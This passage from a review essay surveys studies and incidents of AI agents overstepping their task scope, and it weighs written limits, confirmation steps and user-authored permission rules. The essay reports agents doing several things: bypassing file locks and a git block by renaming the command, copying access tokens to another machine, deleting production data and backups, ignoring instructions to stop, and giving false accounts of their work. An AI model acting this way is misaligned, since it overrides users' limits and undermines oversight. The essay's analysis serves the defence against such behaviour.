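| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |

Llama did the least damage of the nine because it was too weak to finish what it started, much like Trinity in ScopeBench.

The 80.8 per cent should not be compared with the figures from the other studies. Qu and colleagues don't count intentions at all. Shayegani and colleagues also refined their tasks through pilot runs until the tasks reliably brought out the fault, so the rate can't show how common it is in ordinary use. The models are all from 2025 or earlier, and the judge was checked against people on only 48 runs by one model. Some of the tasks also aren't about scope. In one, a user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everybody full access to them, and an agent that foolishly complies is still doing exactly what she authorised.

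### Incidents and complaints

Out-of-scope actions have caused losses outside experiments. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased the production database of the company PocketOS during a migration in 2026. The Cursor agent also erased the backup, which was on the same volume.

Developers report similar behaviour. According to company documents that Lim and Neo quote, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 got round a security check that blocked the command `git` by giving the command another name. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. Both companies found these cases in their internal traffic, which outside researchers can't examine, and single examples aren't enough to calculate a rate to compare with the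 benchmarks.

User complaints give some idea of whether agents ask too little or too much. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect.

| Complaint | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Acted outside the task | 7.5% |
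| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% |
| Asked for permission or input needlessly | 1.2% |

Complaints that an agent failed to ask were more than three times as common as complaints that it asked needlessly. Complaints that it kept running without making progress were more common than any of these, at 15.4 per cent.

Mittal and colleagues stress that these shares don't measure how often the failures happen. In their survey of 73 experienced users, how often users had met each failure was unrelated to how often Reddit users reported it. The surveyed users rated bypassed security controls as the most serious failure and needless questions as one of the least serious. They also tended to expect the serious failures to be hard to notice. Complaints could well understate overreach relative to excessive caution, because users notice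 unnecessary questions but may never learn that an agent read a private file.

### Why agents overstep

An agent might overstep because it pursues its target regardless of the consequences, as the ideal broom does. It might fail to infer unstated limits. Its training might have rewarded finishing tasks so consistently that it acts when it should ask. Or its tools might let it do too much. More than one of these causes can apply to the same agent, but some of the experiments help to distinguish them.

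Stating a limit should help if agents cross it because it was unstated. Lim and Neo repeated the locked-file scenario with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had bypassed the lock in about nine out of ten audits without the rule, never did so with it. They had apparently treated the lock as a fault to repair, an understandable mistake when a program reports only that it can't write to a file.

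Kimi K3 still bypassed the lock in 13 of 100 audits. In one, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and concluded, "I need to work around it." Pursuit of the target fits that case well, and poor inference can't explain it. In another case, which looks more like haste, Kimi K3 tried to unlock the file, reread the rule, and then put its change in a file it was allowed to edit.

ScopeBench also states the limits on what the agent may do, so its high violation rates suggest that the target strongly influences behaviour. But the results rule out the general explanation that agents pursue the target regardless of limits. An agent that pursued only the code would submit it equally often with and without the limits. Opus 4.8 went from 81.1 per cent without them to 9.4 per cent with them, and even Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest violation rate, succeeded less than half as often with them.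 Some of that drop could reflect confusion rather than restraint. A sharper test would add a permitted but slower route to each task, which Caldwell and colleagues name as a natural next step.

Out-of-scope edits are harder to attribute to a target in the scenario where the user only asks questions, because the user never set a target that required an edit. When asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek V4 Pro made the change and reported, "I've implemented it locally." In another audit, Kimi K3 wrote that the user's message was a question but might be "inviting a solution". These models seem to guess what the user wants next and to favour action.

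Training could have taught them that habit. Moonshot speculates that Kimi K3's excessive initiative comes from training on long tasks. This is plausible because a reward for finished work penalises an agent that stops to ask a question nobody answers. None of these experiments tests the idea, which would require training copies of one model with different rewards and comparing how often they overstep.

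The evidence on permissive tools is stronger, because Qu and colleagues ran the same model in different products. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 per cent of runs in OpenHands and 27.7 per cent in Claude Code. A product can determine how often a model's tendency to overstep results in an action such as deleting a backup, but it can't create that tendency.

### Stating the scope

A written limit takes almost no effort to add, and its effect depends on why the agent would otherwise have crossed it. Such a limit stopped two models from unlocking files they had assumed were broken. Written limits had much less effect across the 500 scenarios, and in ScopeBench, where obeying them meant failing the task, agents broke them in 13 to 66 per cent of runs.

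More formal language doesn't seem to help. Caldwell and colleagues gave each set of limits once as a short casual message and once as a contract-like document with lists of what was in and out of scope. Neither version did consistently better, although 30 tasks are too few to rule out a modest difference.

A user also has to think of a limit before she can state it. The owner of `.env.old` could have written "don't delete credentials", but if she had remembered the file was there, she would probably have moved it. She faces the same problem as a designer trying to list everything a robot mustn't break.

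### Asking first

Requiring confirmation before an irreversible action doesn't depend on such foresight, but the agent must not be able to bypass the requirement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A model may not follow an instruction in its prompt, whereas software that blocks the delete command until a person clicks "allow" works regardless of the model's output.

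A person asked to approve an out-of-scope action may still click "allow". Yan tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were out of scope, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight routine actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that were out of scope. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

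| Method | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the participant was asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model refers doubtful actions | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Even people who considered each action separately approved two in five of the excessive ones. About a third of these people approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, the kind of irreversible step that confirmation is meant to catch.

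### Permissions that users write

People using standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for differences between actions, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people who had a model's help, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

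Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to decide later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the time, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable, given the available categories. The assistant had to spend money to book a ride to the airport, so a "never spend money" rule would have blocked the ride as well as the lounge pass. The problem of scope is to separate what a task needs from what it doesn't, and a category such as spending can't make that distinction.

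It is less clear why people with rules approved so much more when asked. Those who chose "never" for a category weren't counted in it, which may have left the more permissive participants. That can't be the full explanation, because 60 per cent of all excessive actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already been careful.

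The result calls for caution because nobody's real money or messages were at stake, the whole session took about 11 minutes, and Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Some of the approvals may also not have been mistakes. All 31 participants in the rules group who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and it is hard to call an action unauthorised once the user has agreed to it. The experiment measures how well each method held an assistant to its original task, but users sometimes want something different later.

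The rules cut the number of interrupting prompts from 18 to about 11, but this did not clearly save time. After counting the time spent writing the rules, the saving was about 13 seconds, which could have been chance. Because the rules only need to be written once, they might save more time over many days than they take to write.

In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, users who had experienced overreach often changed what the agent was allowed to do. One participant stopped trusting the agent's summaries and began inspecting the record of changes before accepting any work. This is a sensible precaution, since false accounts of what an agent had done made up 10.3 per cent of the failures reported on Reddit. But inspection reveals a deletion only after it has happened, so users also need a way to recover the file. PocketOS's backup would have been more useful on a volume that the agent couldn't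 reach.

Caldwell and colleagues likewise advise against relying on wording in place of technical containment, monitoring and review of what an agent does while it runs. Their tasks have so far been used only to compare models, but someone could also use them to measure how well such controls work by keeping the model fixed and varying the controls.
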